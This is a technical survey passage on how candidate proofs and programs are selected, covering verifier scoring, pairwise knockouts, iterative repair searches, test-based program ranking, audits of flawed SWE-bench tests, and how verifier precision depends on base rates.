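Two studies from 2025 disagreed about which approach picks better proofs. The Open Proof Corpus paper found that comparing all pairs beat judging proofs one by one, while the paper on fine-grained grading found that judging on a seven-point scale beat the tournament. To settle the matter, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues ran both methods on both groups' test sets in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), a study led from NVIDIA. They used two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, as judges and repeated every experiment with eight random seeds because the results varied so much.

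Mahdavi and colleagues found that the better method changed with the test set and the judging model. The seven-point scale was not consistently better than a yes or no at picking correct proofs, although the proofs it picked earned more points on average. They take this as a sign that the finer scale is better at finding the best of the incorrect proofs. Showing the judge a reference proof or a marking scheme didn't help either, and it made Qwen3-235B worse.

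More judgments per proof helped up to about 32, after which the gains levelled off. That plateau fits the distinction between random and habitual error, since averaging removes a judge's random errors but not its habitual ones. Averaging the scores of several models generally failed to beat the best single model, though mixing judges might be expected to help at that point. The one exception involved a small model trained on proofs from the same corpus as the test, and Mahdavi and colleagues attributed it to the model's familiarity with that corpus.

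Both test sets are small. One has 60 problems with eight proofs each, and the other has 29 problems with 16 proofs each. Only 14 of those 29 problems have a correct proof in the pool, so a perfect selector would score 48%. Each of the 29 problems is worth 3.4 percentage points, so a two-problem difference between methods is almost seven points. Repeating the runs with new seeds averages out randomness in the judge's choices, but the uncertainty from having so few problems remains. "No clear winner" may therefore mean that the two methods are about equally good, or that there are too few graded proofs to tell them apart.

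### A knockout followed by judging

Because the knockout takes little compute and repeated judging is thorough, Mahdavi and colleagues combined them. The generator writes a large pool of proofs, and a knockout narrows the pool to a small group. Their method then judges each remaining proof many times and returns the one with the highest average score.

With 256 proofs, 16 survivors and 32 judgments per survivor, the knockout takes 240 comparisons, because each comparison removes one proof. Judging the survivors takes another 512 calls, for a total of 752. This is about an eleventh of the 8,192 calls needed to judge all 256 proofs 32 times each. The knockout is the weak point, because a correct proof can lose a single comparison and never reach the judging stage.

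On problems with a numerical answer, the hybrid matched or beat the comparison method alone and clearly beat a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B, it correctly answered every question of the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, in all eight runs. The evidence on proofs is much thinner. Mahdavi and colleagues tried the 256-proof version on only one problem, problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which they chose because GPT-OSS-120B can only just solve it. The hybrid returned a correct proof half the time, and a comparison baseline without the enlarged search never did. They do not report the number of runs in the main text.

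### Writing more or judging more

The 256-proof hybrid makes about three judging calls for every proof it writes. Whether that is a good use of compute depends on what else the same compute could buy. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured this for problems with a final answer, where the alternative is to write more solutions and take a vote. They express the cost of a run as

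C = S(1 + λV),

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of judgments of each solution, and λ is the length of a judgment divided by the length of a solution. The unit is the cost of writing one solution. Their trained verifier wrote analyses about twice as long as the solutions, so λ = 2, and judging 16 solutions 32 times each costs 16 × 65 = 1,040 units. The same compute would pay for a vote among 1,040 solutions.

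Verifiers looked efficient in earlier comparisons because they ignored the compute used for judging. With a small Llama model on 128 competition problems, the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. When Singhi and colleagues included the compute for judging, the verifier needed eight times as much compute as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. On harder questions from the 2024 AIME, the verifier nearly doubled voting's accuracy but used 256 times the compute. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so a system with compute to spare gains nothing by voting on more.

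Proofs can't be put to a vote, so this comparison has no direct counterpart for them. The other half of the study is more useful here because it covers how to divide a budget between writing solutions and judging them when a verifier makes the choice. Singhi and colleagues tested many combinations and found that, for a budget C, the best number of solutions grew roughly as C^0.57 and the best number of judgments per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the budget, a system should write about 3.7 times as many solutions and judge each one about 2.5 times as often.

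The exponents were measured on small models from 2024 answering questions with final answers, and the balance depends on the verifier's quality. In the same study, an untrained verifier needed up to 16 times as much compute as a trained one to reach the same accuracy. Proof systems use very different splits.

### A second model as the critic

In the NVIDIA hybrid, one model writes, compares and judges the proofs. In *TCS-Bench*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) give a reason to add a second model. Their benchmark, built mainly at Google, has 300 theorems from recent theoretical computer science papers, each with the definitions and earlier results needed to prove it. They ran the same proof-search program with Gemini 3.1 Pro and again with Gemini 3.7 Flash, producing two proofs of every theorem.

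To choose between the two models' proofs, the second model writes eight critiques of the first model's proof. If more than half accept the proof, the system submits it. Otherwise, the system submits the second model's proof, which has not been critiqued.

| | Theorems proved, of 300 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Search with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 162 | 54.0% |
| Search with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 165 | 55.0% |
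| Choice between the two by critiques | 213 | 71.0% |
| Oracle best-of-two | 217 | 72.3% |

The figures imply that both searches succeeded on 110 theorems and exactly one succeeded on 107. The choice mattered only for those 107, and the rule chose correctly on 103 of them, compared with about 54 expected from a coin flip. Most of the gain comes from the two models solving different theorems, since a selector can't help when both runs succeed or both fail.

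The rule also relies on models judging each other's proofs better than their own. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, it did so unanimously in 93.4% of cases, so its critiques did little to separate its good proofs from its bad ones. The other model's critiques separated them much better, and were more favourable to a correct proof than to an incorrect one about 85 to 90% of the time. The cutoff hardly mattered, since every setting from zero to seven acceptances out of eight gave between 68.3% and 71.0%.

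An automated grader produced all of these scores. It runs another Gemini model four times to compare each submission with the published proof, and passes the submission if at least three runs approve. The grader agreed with human experts on more than 90% of 100 labelled proofs. At an error rate near 10%, it would misgrade up to 30 of the 300 theorems. That is too few to explain a gain of 48, but far more than the four theorems that separate the selection from its ceiling, so the claim of "almost perfect selection" is less certain than the claim of a large gain. The writers, the critics and the grader are also all Gemini models, so a proof with a mistake that they all tend to miss would count as a success.

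### Using judgments to write new proofs

A generative verifier's analysis may identify the exact step where a proof fails, but ranking finished proofs uses only the score. Tomihari and Ichikawa therefore feed the analysis back to the generator.

Their method first ranks the pool. The result looks unreliable if the best score is below 0.5 or the verifier has left at least three of its judgments on essential criteria undecided. The model then writes three more candidates: a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up, and a fresh solution by a different approach. The prompts present the verifier's criticisms as suspicions to re-examine, so that an invented fault does less damage. The original winner stays in the pool, and the verifier selects again under the same criteria.

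Besides the nine improvements reported earlier, the sixteen combinations of model and benchmark included four ties and three losses. The results on 1,055 programming problems help explain why the gains were small. For 117 of these problems, all five of Gemma 4's original programs were wrong, and the method found a correct one for 18 of them. The other model, Qwen3, had 215 such problems, and the method found a correct program for 7. But on problems where the original pool contained a correct program, the full procedure returned a wrong one 18 times with Gemma and 8 times with Qwen, which cancelled the recoveries.

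The final accuracy with Gemma was 88.91%, exactly the highest that selection from the original pool could have reached. Adding candidates raises this ceiling but also gives the verifier more wrong candidates to select by mistake, so the net effect on accuracy depends on how good the verifier is. Tomihari and Ichikawa do not claim statistical significance, and they tested programs and final answers rather than proofs.

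### DeepSeekMath-V2's search

For written proofs, DeepSeek had already combined repair with selection on a much larger scale. Shao and colleagues describe a search in which one model, DeepSeekMath-V2, writes the proofs and also judges them:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the problem and 64 independent analyses of each proof. A proof's score is the average over its analyses.
2. The system keeps the 64 highest-scoring proofs in the pool.
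3. It pairs each of them with eight of its analyses. The draw is random but favours analyses that report a fault, since an analysis without a complaint gives the model nothing to fix.
4. For each of the 512 pairs, the model writes a revised proof, and the new proofs join the pool.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 16 times. It stops early if some proof passes all 64 of its analyses.

The first step alone takes 4,096 analyses. If every revised proof also gets 64 analyses, as the stopping rule implies, a search that runs for all 16 rounds produces more than 8,000 proofs and about half a million analyses for one problem.

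The stopping rule is a strict form of sampling proofs until one is accepted. Suppose the analyses are independent. If each accepts a wrong proof 90% of the time, the proof passes all 64 about once in 850 attempts. If the flaw is subtle enough that each analysis misses it 99% of the time, the proof passes more than half the time. The rule can also reject correct proofs, since one that each analysis accepts 98% of the time passes all 64 in only 27% of attempts. The search then continues, so these rejections use more compute but don't lead the rule to accept a wrong proof.

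Mathematical experts, whom the paper does not name, graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem in three contests.

| Contest | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on a fifth | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the twelfth | 118 of 120 points |

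The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the highest human score on that Putnam was 90. The proofs that solved a problem had passed all 64 analyses, and when the model failed to solve a problem, it had usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. The model therefore judged its own work well on these 24 problems, in contrast to the poor self-judgment in TCS-Bench. The most likely reason is that DeepSeek had rewarded its model for finding real faults during training. However, the sample is small and contains only contest problems, and the experts graded only the proofs that the search had ranked first.

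A separate team, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), tried the same kind of search with a far smaller model in *QED-Nano*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs and ran it inside several search procedures on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems.

| Procedure | Average grade | Tokens, relative to one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40.0% | 1 |
| Three rounds of summarising and continuing | 44.0% | 2.5 |
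| DeepSeek's search | 54.0% | 17 |
| Summaries of several parallel attempts, fed to later ones | 56.9% | 22 |

This version of DeepSeek's search used 17 times the tokens of a single attempt, so it must have been much smaller than the original, which starts with 64 proofs. It still raised the grade by 14 points. The last procedure did slightly better, but its result had a spread of 5.9 points, so the order of the two is uncertain. Google's Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs. A human evaluator who reviewed a sample agreed with it on most problems, though it was occasionally a little generous. According to that evaluator, DeepSeek's search helped mainly where the small model had made a serious but fixable mistake.

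### MaxProof's search

MiniMax modeled its MaxProof search for the M3 model on an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population through selection and variation. In a typical configuration, M3 writes 32 proofs and checks each one four times. The checks produce a score between 0 and 1, and M3 also writes a one-sentence summary of each proof's idea and main problem.

In each round the system picks four high-scoring proofs that differ from one another, and M3 writes two descendants of each: a patch, which repairs the proof locally, and a rewrite, which reorganises the argument from a new direction. Using both reduces the risk of endlessly patching a hopeless approach or ruining a nearly correct proof by rewriting it. The prompt includes summaries of other candidates so that a descendant can avoid their mistakes. The eight new proofs go through the same four checks and join the population.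 Proofs that have already passed every check are not revised and go straight to the final stage.

The search runs for at most ten rounds, producing at most 112 proofs and 448 checks. This is a small fraction of the work in DeepSeek's longest searches.

With only four checks, a wrong proof that passes each one 70% of the time passes all four 24% of the time. MaxProof therefore stops early only when at least two proofs have passed all four of their checks. This guards against one wrong proof passing by luck, but two proofs descended from the same parent can inherit the same flaw.

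When the search ends, the proofs with perfect records enter a knockout. If fewer than two proofs have perfect records, the four highest-scoring proofs enter instead. Three votes decide each comparison. MiniMax says it compares proofs directly at this stage because the scores no longer separate the best ones, while a direct comparison still can. The company also credits some of its largest gains to an instruction in the checking prompt that tells the model to separate what the proof contains from what the model has filled in itself.

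MiniMax reports that M3 with MaxProof exceeded the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Its account gives no point totals and does not name the graders, so these results are harder to assess than DeepSeek's.

MiniMax tracked the score of the best proof in MaxProof's pool, out of 7 points, on six problems. Some pools had a full-score proof among the first 32, while in others the best score rose over later rounds. MaxProof sometimes returned the best proof in the pool, but that proof still fell short of full marks. On other problems the pool held a better proof than the one it returned, so the failure was in selection, not generation. When a search reaches its tenth round, only four proofs go to the final, chosen by four checks each, so a better proof that ranked fifth is never compared with them.

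## Ranking candidate programs with learned scorers and tests

The selection rules so far have all depended on a model's judgment, because a proof in ordinary language has to be read. Programs can also be run, so execution-based rankers run the candidates and look at their outputs, while execution-free rankers read the code and predict whether it is correct. Many systems combine the two approaches, for example by having a model write the tests.

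The tests that decide the final grade are usually hidden from the system, so a ranker that runs code has to use the examples in the problem statement or model-written tests, which may be wrong. Passing these doesn't guarantee that a program will pass the hidden tests.

### Ranking programs by reading them

An execution-free ranker works like the outcome-trained verifiers described earlier, except that its training labels come from running tests instead of from an answer key. Inala and colleagues introduced an early example, fault-aware code rankers, in 2022. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such rankers as models trained to predict whether a program is correct or what kind of error it contains.

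How well a learned scorer ranks programs depends on the kind of program. In *TIPCODER*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter reward model for code to choose between two programs without running either. On two benchmarks of short Python functions, its choices often scored higher than a single attempt. On BigCodeBench, where the tasks involve software libraries and complicated function calls, they consistently scored lower. Choosing at random between a good program and a weaker one would also lower the score, so this result doesn't prove that the reward model preferred wrong programs.

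Ma and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reward model choose among 64 programs per problem. They tested it with two generators on five sets of contest problems, and it did worse than a random pick in seven of the ten combinations. But the model was trained on preferences between responses, so this is weak evidence about rankers trained on test outcomes.

### Running programs and grouping those that behave alike

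AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, sampled a very large number of programs, filtered out those that failed the example tests, and grouped the rest by how they behaved on further inputs. It treated a large group as a sign of correctness, on the assumption that correct programs behave the same way.

CodeT, a method from 2023, asks a model to write complete tests, each with an input and an expected output. It groups the programs that pass the same tests. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, give its score as

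score = (number of programs in the group) × (number of tests the group passes)

Suppose the task is again to return the largest number in a list. The generator writes five programs and a model writes four tests.

| Program | 3, 1, 2 (expected 3) | 5 (expected 5) | 2, 9, 4 (expected 9) | −4, −2 (expected −2) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 starts from the first item and moves up | 3 | 5 | 9 | −2 | 4 |
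| P2 sorts the list and returns the last item | 3 | 5 | 9 | −2 | 4 |
| P3 starts from 0 and moves up | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| P4 drops negative items and returns the largest of the rest, or 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| P5 returns the first item | 3 | 5 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

P1 and P2 form a group with a score of 2 × 4 = 8. P3 and P4 form a group with a score of 2 × 3 = 6, and P5 scores 1 × 2 = 2. CodeT returns P1 or P2, and both are correct.

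If the generator had made the P3 mistake in P2 as well, P1 would be alone with a score of 1 × 4 = 4, while the three faulty programs would score 3 × 3 = 9. CodeT would then return a wrong program, although P1 passes every test. CodeT counts agreement as well as passed tests because a generated test can be wrong, and a program that fails one test but agrees with many other programs may still be right. P1 would not overtake the faulty group until the model had written seven tests that contain only negative numbers.

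A wrong test can instead prevent CodeT from separating correct programs from faulty ones. If the model had written −4 as the expected output for the last list, the original P1, P2, P3 and P4 would all pass the same three tests and form one group with a score of 12.

On a hard contest problem, working out the correct output for an input can be as difficult as solving the problem. Ma and colleagues therefore generate only inputs and rank the programs by majority vote. On each input, every program that returned the most common output gets a point, and the program with the most points is selected. In the original example, P1 to P4 tie with four points each, because two programs return −2 for the last list and two return 0. In the version with three faulty programs, those three get four points each and P1 gets three, and each further list of negative numbers widens the gap. Like majority voting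 on final answers, this method fails when most candidates share a mistake.

### Searching for inputs that separate programs

An input on which all the candidates agree doesn't help to choose between them, and candidates often agree on random inputs. When Ma and colleagues tried the vote on problems from USACO, an American programming olympiad, 16 inputs from the official test suite worked much better than 64 random ones.

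The Agentic Verifier is a 30-billion-parameter model trained to find inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs. It receives a problem and the two candidates, runs code over several turns, then writes a small program that generates one test input. The reward is 1 if the candidates' outputs differ on that input, 0 if they match, and −1 if the input is invalid or missing. Before this reinforcement learning stage, the model learned to imitate about 60,000 successful sessions by a larger model.

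The verifier learns to expose disagreements between the two candidates, and the vote then chooses one. The reward doesn't depend on which candidate is right.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved when each method chose among 64 programs by Qwen3-235B.

| Selector | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 75.4 | 74.7 | 37.1 | 23.6 | 39.7 |
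| General reward model, reading only | 73.6 | 74.9 | 34.9 | 22.0 | 34.4 |
| CodeT | 80.4 | 79.2 | 40.6 | 27.4 | 46.9 |
| Vote on random inputs | 82.2 | 78.9 | 44.2 | 29.7 | 45.4 |
| Vote on Agentic Verifier inputs | 84.1 | 82.9 | 48.6 | 31.2 | 50.9 |

The Agentic Verifier beats random inputs by 1.5 to 5.5 points. Some of these leads amount to very few problems, since the CodeForces set has only 64 and ICPC-Eval has 118. The comparison also favours the verifier because equal numbers of inputs don't mean equal compute. Every method that ran code was limited to 512 inputs or tests per problem, but the verifier ran a whole multi-turn session for each input, whereas one random generator program can produce many.

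Training the verifier improved results on OJBench. With 64 inputs per problem, the trained 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 47.3%. In the same role, an untrained model of the same size reached 43.3% and an untrained 235-billion-parameter model reached 43.2%.

Problems that accept several correct outputs are a difficulty for output voting too, because two correct programs can disagree and split the vote.

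### Training a ranker on execution results

Running programs can also supply the labels for a ranker that runs nothing when it chooses. Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, did this with a single model that both writes programs and ranks them. For each of about 10,000 contest problems, the model wrote 64 programs, and a sandbox ran them against the tests. The researchers split the programs into groups of four and kept the groups that contained at least one correct and one wrong program. The model then learned to read the four programs and write out a ranking, with this reward:

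R = (correct–wrong pairs in the right order) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

Suppose programs a and c are correct and b and d are wrong, which gives four correct–wrong pairs. The ranking a, b, c, d orders three of these pairs correctly but puts b ahead of c, so the reward is 0.75. Two correct programs are never compared, because the tests don't distinguish them. A response without a valid ranking gets a negative reward.

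This reward measures the whole order, but best-of-n uses only the top-ranked program. If one program of four is correct and the model ranks it second, the reward is 2/3 but the system returns a wrong program. If three are correct and the model ranks the wrong one second, the reward is only 1/3 although the system returns a correct program. In 57.3% of the training groups for the main model, three of the four programs were correct.

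For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, training raised the accuracy of choosing among four programs on LiveCodeBench from 68.7% to 72.6%. When Jiao and colleagues used the trained model only to judge the original model's programs, accuracy was 70.4%. The remaining 2.2 points came from better programs. The share of individual programs that were correct rose from 65.4% to 68.5%, although training never rewarded writing code. Supervised training on the same rankings improved judging but not code writing.

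### Fifty submissions at the informatics olympiad

In some settings the official grader gives feedback during the search. Contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) can submit up to 50 programs per problem and see how many points each earns on the problem's subtasks. The selector then only has to include a good program among its submissions, rather than identify the single best one.

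Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, built a procedure around this limit, called GenCorrect, and ran it with specially trained versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Each of its five rounds has four steps:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs, and the system compiles them and discards invalid ones.
2. The system selects up to ten programs that are as different as possible. It starts with one that a simple heuristic favours and keeps adding the program that is least like its nearest neighbour among those already selected.
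3. Every other program joins the selected program it most resembles. The heuristic's favourite in each of the ten clusters goes to the grader.
4. The next round's prompt includes the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs.

For step 2, suppose the system has already selected two programs. Candidate e has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to them, and candidate f has similarities of 0.5 and 0.6. Candidate e is 0.1 away from its nearest selected program and f is 0.4 away, so the system selects f. This rule keeps the system from using its ten submissions on near copies of one idea.

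Choosing ten of 200 programs still loses many points. On the 2025 problems, the smaller of the two models averaged 360.6 points out of 600 after the first round. Grading all 200 of its programs and keeping the best result on each subtask would have given about 461. Five rounds of feedback raised the average to 468.

For the 2026 olympiad, the researchers enlarged the last round to 1,000 programs and changed how the system chose ten of them. The model wrote 50 scripts for generating test inputs, along with validators that reject illegal inputs. The system kept 100 valid inputs and ran every program on them. The model then wrote a scoring script based on the subtask criteria, and the system submitted the ten highest-ranked programs to the grader.

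The system scored 535.4 points during the contest hours, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant and 361.12 for the gold-medal threshold. It ran on up to 760 GPUs, and the olympiad neither supervised the run nor ranked it. Five later runs of the ordinary procedure, without the enlarged last round, averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score falls within that range, so these results don't show that the new selection method helped.

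### Choosing among patches to real repositories

Programming contests use short, self-contained programs, but most software work changes an existing code base, or repository. Such a change is called a patch. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for this work, takes reported problems ("issues") from open-source Python projects. A patch succeeds if it passes hidden tests that failed before the fix and doesn't break tests that already passed. Coding agents produce patches by reading files and running commands over many turns, and the record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

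Some early entries on the SWE-bench leaderboards chose patches by their similarity to other candidates. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes majority voting and a system that converted patches into vectors, clustered them, and submitted the patch nearest the centre of the largest cluster. This measures how similar the patches look, but similar-looking patches may behave differently.

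Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a ranker that reads the entire trajectory and answers YES or NO to whether the patch solves the issue. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so probabilities of 0.6 for YES and 0.2 for NO give a score of 0.75. The training examples were trajectories from Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4 models, labeled by whether the patch passed the tests.

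Without running any tests, the ranker chose among 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that experts had screened for faulty tasks. Its choices raised the share of solved tasks from 51.6% to 62.0% for a smaller Qwen3-Coder model and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a larger one. Rankers trained on more than 20,000 examples generally chose better as the number of attempts grew, but those trained on fewer than 5,000 could choose worse.

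The gains are smaller when the generators are stronger and the pool is small. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the pool for each task contained one attempt each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The models solved 76.1% of tasks on average, and a perfect selector would have reached 84.4%. Selection with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier reached 78.2%. This improved on the average by about a quarter of the possible gain and solved seven more tasks than the best single model.

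Scoring patches one at a time can miss a difference that is clear when they are compared directly. *V1* (2026) gives an example from the web framework Django, where entering "14:00" as a duration means 14 minutes but the error message describes the format incorrectly. One patch corrected the message and added help text to the form, while another only added the help text. The verifier picked the incomplete patch when it scored each patch alone and the complete one when it compared them in pairs. The paper also shows cases where individual scoring chose better, consistent with the mixed results for proofs.

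Trajectories are often long, so comparing them takes a lot of computation. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that compares short summaries of the trajectories in small groups, so the verifier never has to process them all at once.

### Tests that reject right code and accept wrong code

The SWE-bench results all take the hidden tests as the standard of correctness. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

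- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. A task from the code checker pylint has tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. A correct patch without a function of that name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One task from the mathematics library SymPy comes from a change that fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.
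- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other task was sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, were flawed.

A model can sometimes pass an unfair test from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Two equally good patches can therefore get different labels if only one uses the names the original author chose. A ranker trained on such labels may learn to prefer patches that resemble the original fix.

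OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final call, judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

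Besides overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions, this audit found misleading prompts and tests that check too little to reject an incomplete fix. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The gap suggests that tests that accept wrong code are harder to spot than tests that reject correct code, perhaps because rejecting correct code leaves a visible failure.

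Frontier models had reached an 80.3% pass rate on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of its tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound ones would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to get that score. Some of those passes must therefore come from weak tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements, or memory.

Contest tests have the same weakness. Ma and colleagues describe a problem in which a program repeatedly removes two adjacent numbers from a list to maximize the sum of their differences. Two programs had passed the official test suite, but on the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, which the Agentic Verifier found, one returned 159 and the other 167. Removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 gives 21 + 61 + 77 = 159. The other program reached 167 by removing numbers that were not adjacent.

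Generated tests also need checking. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) is a dataset for measuring whether a test accepts correct patches and rejects incorrect ones. It contains 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks, 342 of which are from SWE-bench Pro. The labels come from the official tests, so a new test could be penalized for accepting a correct patch that the official test wrongly rejected.

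### Adding a learned judge to the tests

Tests and learned judges make different kinds of mistakes. A test suite that never tries a negative number will always miss a bug that appears only with negative numbers. A learned judge might notice that bug by reading the code, but it may also give different verdicts on two programs that behave identically. Yang and colleagues found this inconsistency in models judging programs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits.

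Their system groups the programs that give the same test results and assigns each group a single judge score, which it combines with the share of tests passed. In a simplified version, the score is 0.6 × share of tests passed + 0.4 × judge score, because a weight of 0.6 worked best in their experiments. Take the earlier example with three faulty programs, and suppose the judge mistakenly gives P1 a score of 0.5 and the faulty group 0.7. P1 gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, and the faulty group gets 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.73. P1 ranks first despite the judge's mistake, and the size of the group no longer affects the ranking. If there were no negative list among the tests, both groups would pass everything, and the judge's scores would put the faulty group first.

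The combined system averaged 65.1% accuracy over nine generators when choosing among ten programs on VerilogEval-v2. A single attempt without selection reached 54.0%, and a perfect selector would have reached 71.3%. CodeT with tests written by GPT-5 reached 59.2%, and the best judge used alone reached 58.5%. The judge reads the code without seeing the test results, because showing them made it follow the tests and lowered accuracy.

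*R2E-Gym* (2025) divides the work of evaluating patches in a similar way. Agents write and run tests, and a 14-billion-parameter model reads the trajectory and estimates the probability that the patch is correct.

When tests exist, a learned scorer can choose among the programs that pass them and check for faults the tests don't cover. Without tests, it can give different scores to two programs that do exactly the same thing, and there are no failed runs to correct it when it is confidently wrong.

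If the generator is strong, even a selector that uses tests may do worse than taking a single answer. GPT-5 solved 85.9% of VerilogEval-v2 with single answers generated without random sampling. Yang and colleagues also had existing rankers choose among ten randomly sampled GPT-5 programs for each problem, and none matched that score. CodeT reached 78.2% using tests written by GPT-5, and the best learned judge reached 83.3%.

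## How well verifier scores track correctness

A verifier's approval is useful only if the solutions it approves are usually correct. A verifier's precision is the share of approved solutions that are correct. Papers more often report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, which can differ greatly from precision.

### Accuracy, precision and the base rate

Precision depends on three quantities. The base rate p is the share of the generator's candidates that are correct. The true positive rate t, also called recall, is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts. The false positive rate f is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Of all candidates, a fraction p·t are correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)·f are wrong and accepted, so

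precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose a generator writes 2,000 proofs, 100 of them correct, and a verifier accepts 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. It accepts 95 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones, so its precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct, is 50%. If only 20 of the 2,000 proofs are correct, it accepts 19 correct proofs and 99 wrong ones, and its precision falls to about 16%. Its accuracy is 95% in both cases. A verifier that rejected every proof would have an accuracy of 95% in the first case and 99% in the second.

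| Base rate p | Precision at t = 0.95, f = 0.05 | Precision at t = 0.95, f = 0.01 | Precision at t = 0.60, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% | 94% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% | 76% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 38% |

When a verifier accepts a proof, the odds that the proof is correct are multiplied by t/f, where t is the fraction of correct proofs it accepts and f is the fraction of incorrect proofs it accepts. If 5% of proofs are correct and t/f = 19, acceptance raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:1. Cutting f from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the ratio five times larger, while raising t from 0.95 to 1 increases it by only about 5%. This is why the verifier in the last column, which rejects 40% of correct proofs, has much better precision on hard problems than the one with f = 0.05.

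The values of t and f can change with the problem and the generator, though the formula treats them as fixed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports results by Zhou and colleagues on a verifier that works without a reference answer. The verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. If t falls to 0.51 on hard problems and f stays at 0.05, precision at a 5% base rate drops from 50% to 35%. The share of wrong responses that the verifier rejected also fell, from 68% to 17%, as the generator became stronger, so measuring f on a weak generator's mistakes would badly underestimate it for a strong one.

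### What a verifier adds to a generator

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a measure that takes the base rate into account:

verifier gain = precision − accuracy of the generator

The generator's accuracy is the base rate p, and the measure gives the gain over p from sampling solutions until the verifier accepts one. In the example with 100 correct proofs out of 2,000, this raises accuracy from 5% to 50%, a gain of 45 percentage points, even though the verifier is no more accurate than one that rejects everything. A verifier's accuracy can therefore understate its usefulness as well as overstate it.

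Lu and colleagues tested the measure by having each of 12 models verify solutions from all 12, giving 144 pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a larger predicted gain improved more, and predicted and actual gains matched more closely with ten attempts than with three. The measure needs only one round of verdicts instead of repeated sampling.

The predicted gain can still overstate the actual gain when some problems are much harder than others. Suppose a generator is right 99% of the time on half the problems and 1% of the time on the other half, with the same verifier as before. The overall base rate is 50%, so precision is 95% and the predicted gain is 45 points. But a system that samples until the verifier accepts returns one solution per problem, and only 16% of its solutions on the hard half are correct. Its accuracy is 58%, a gain of 8 points. Lu and colleagues describe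 verifier gain as a bound on the improvement, and in this example the improvement is far below the bound.

### Models judging their own solutions

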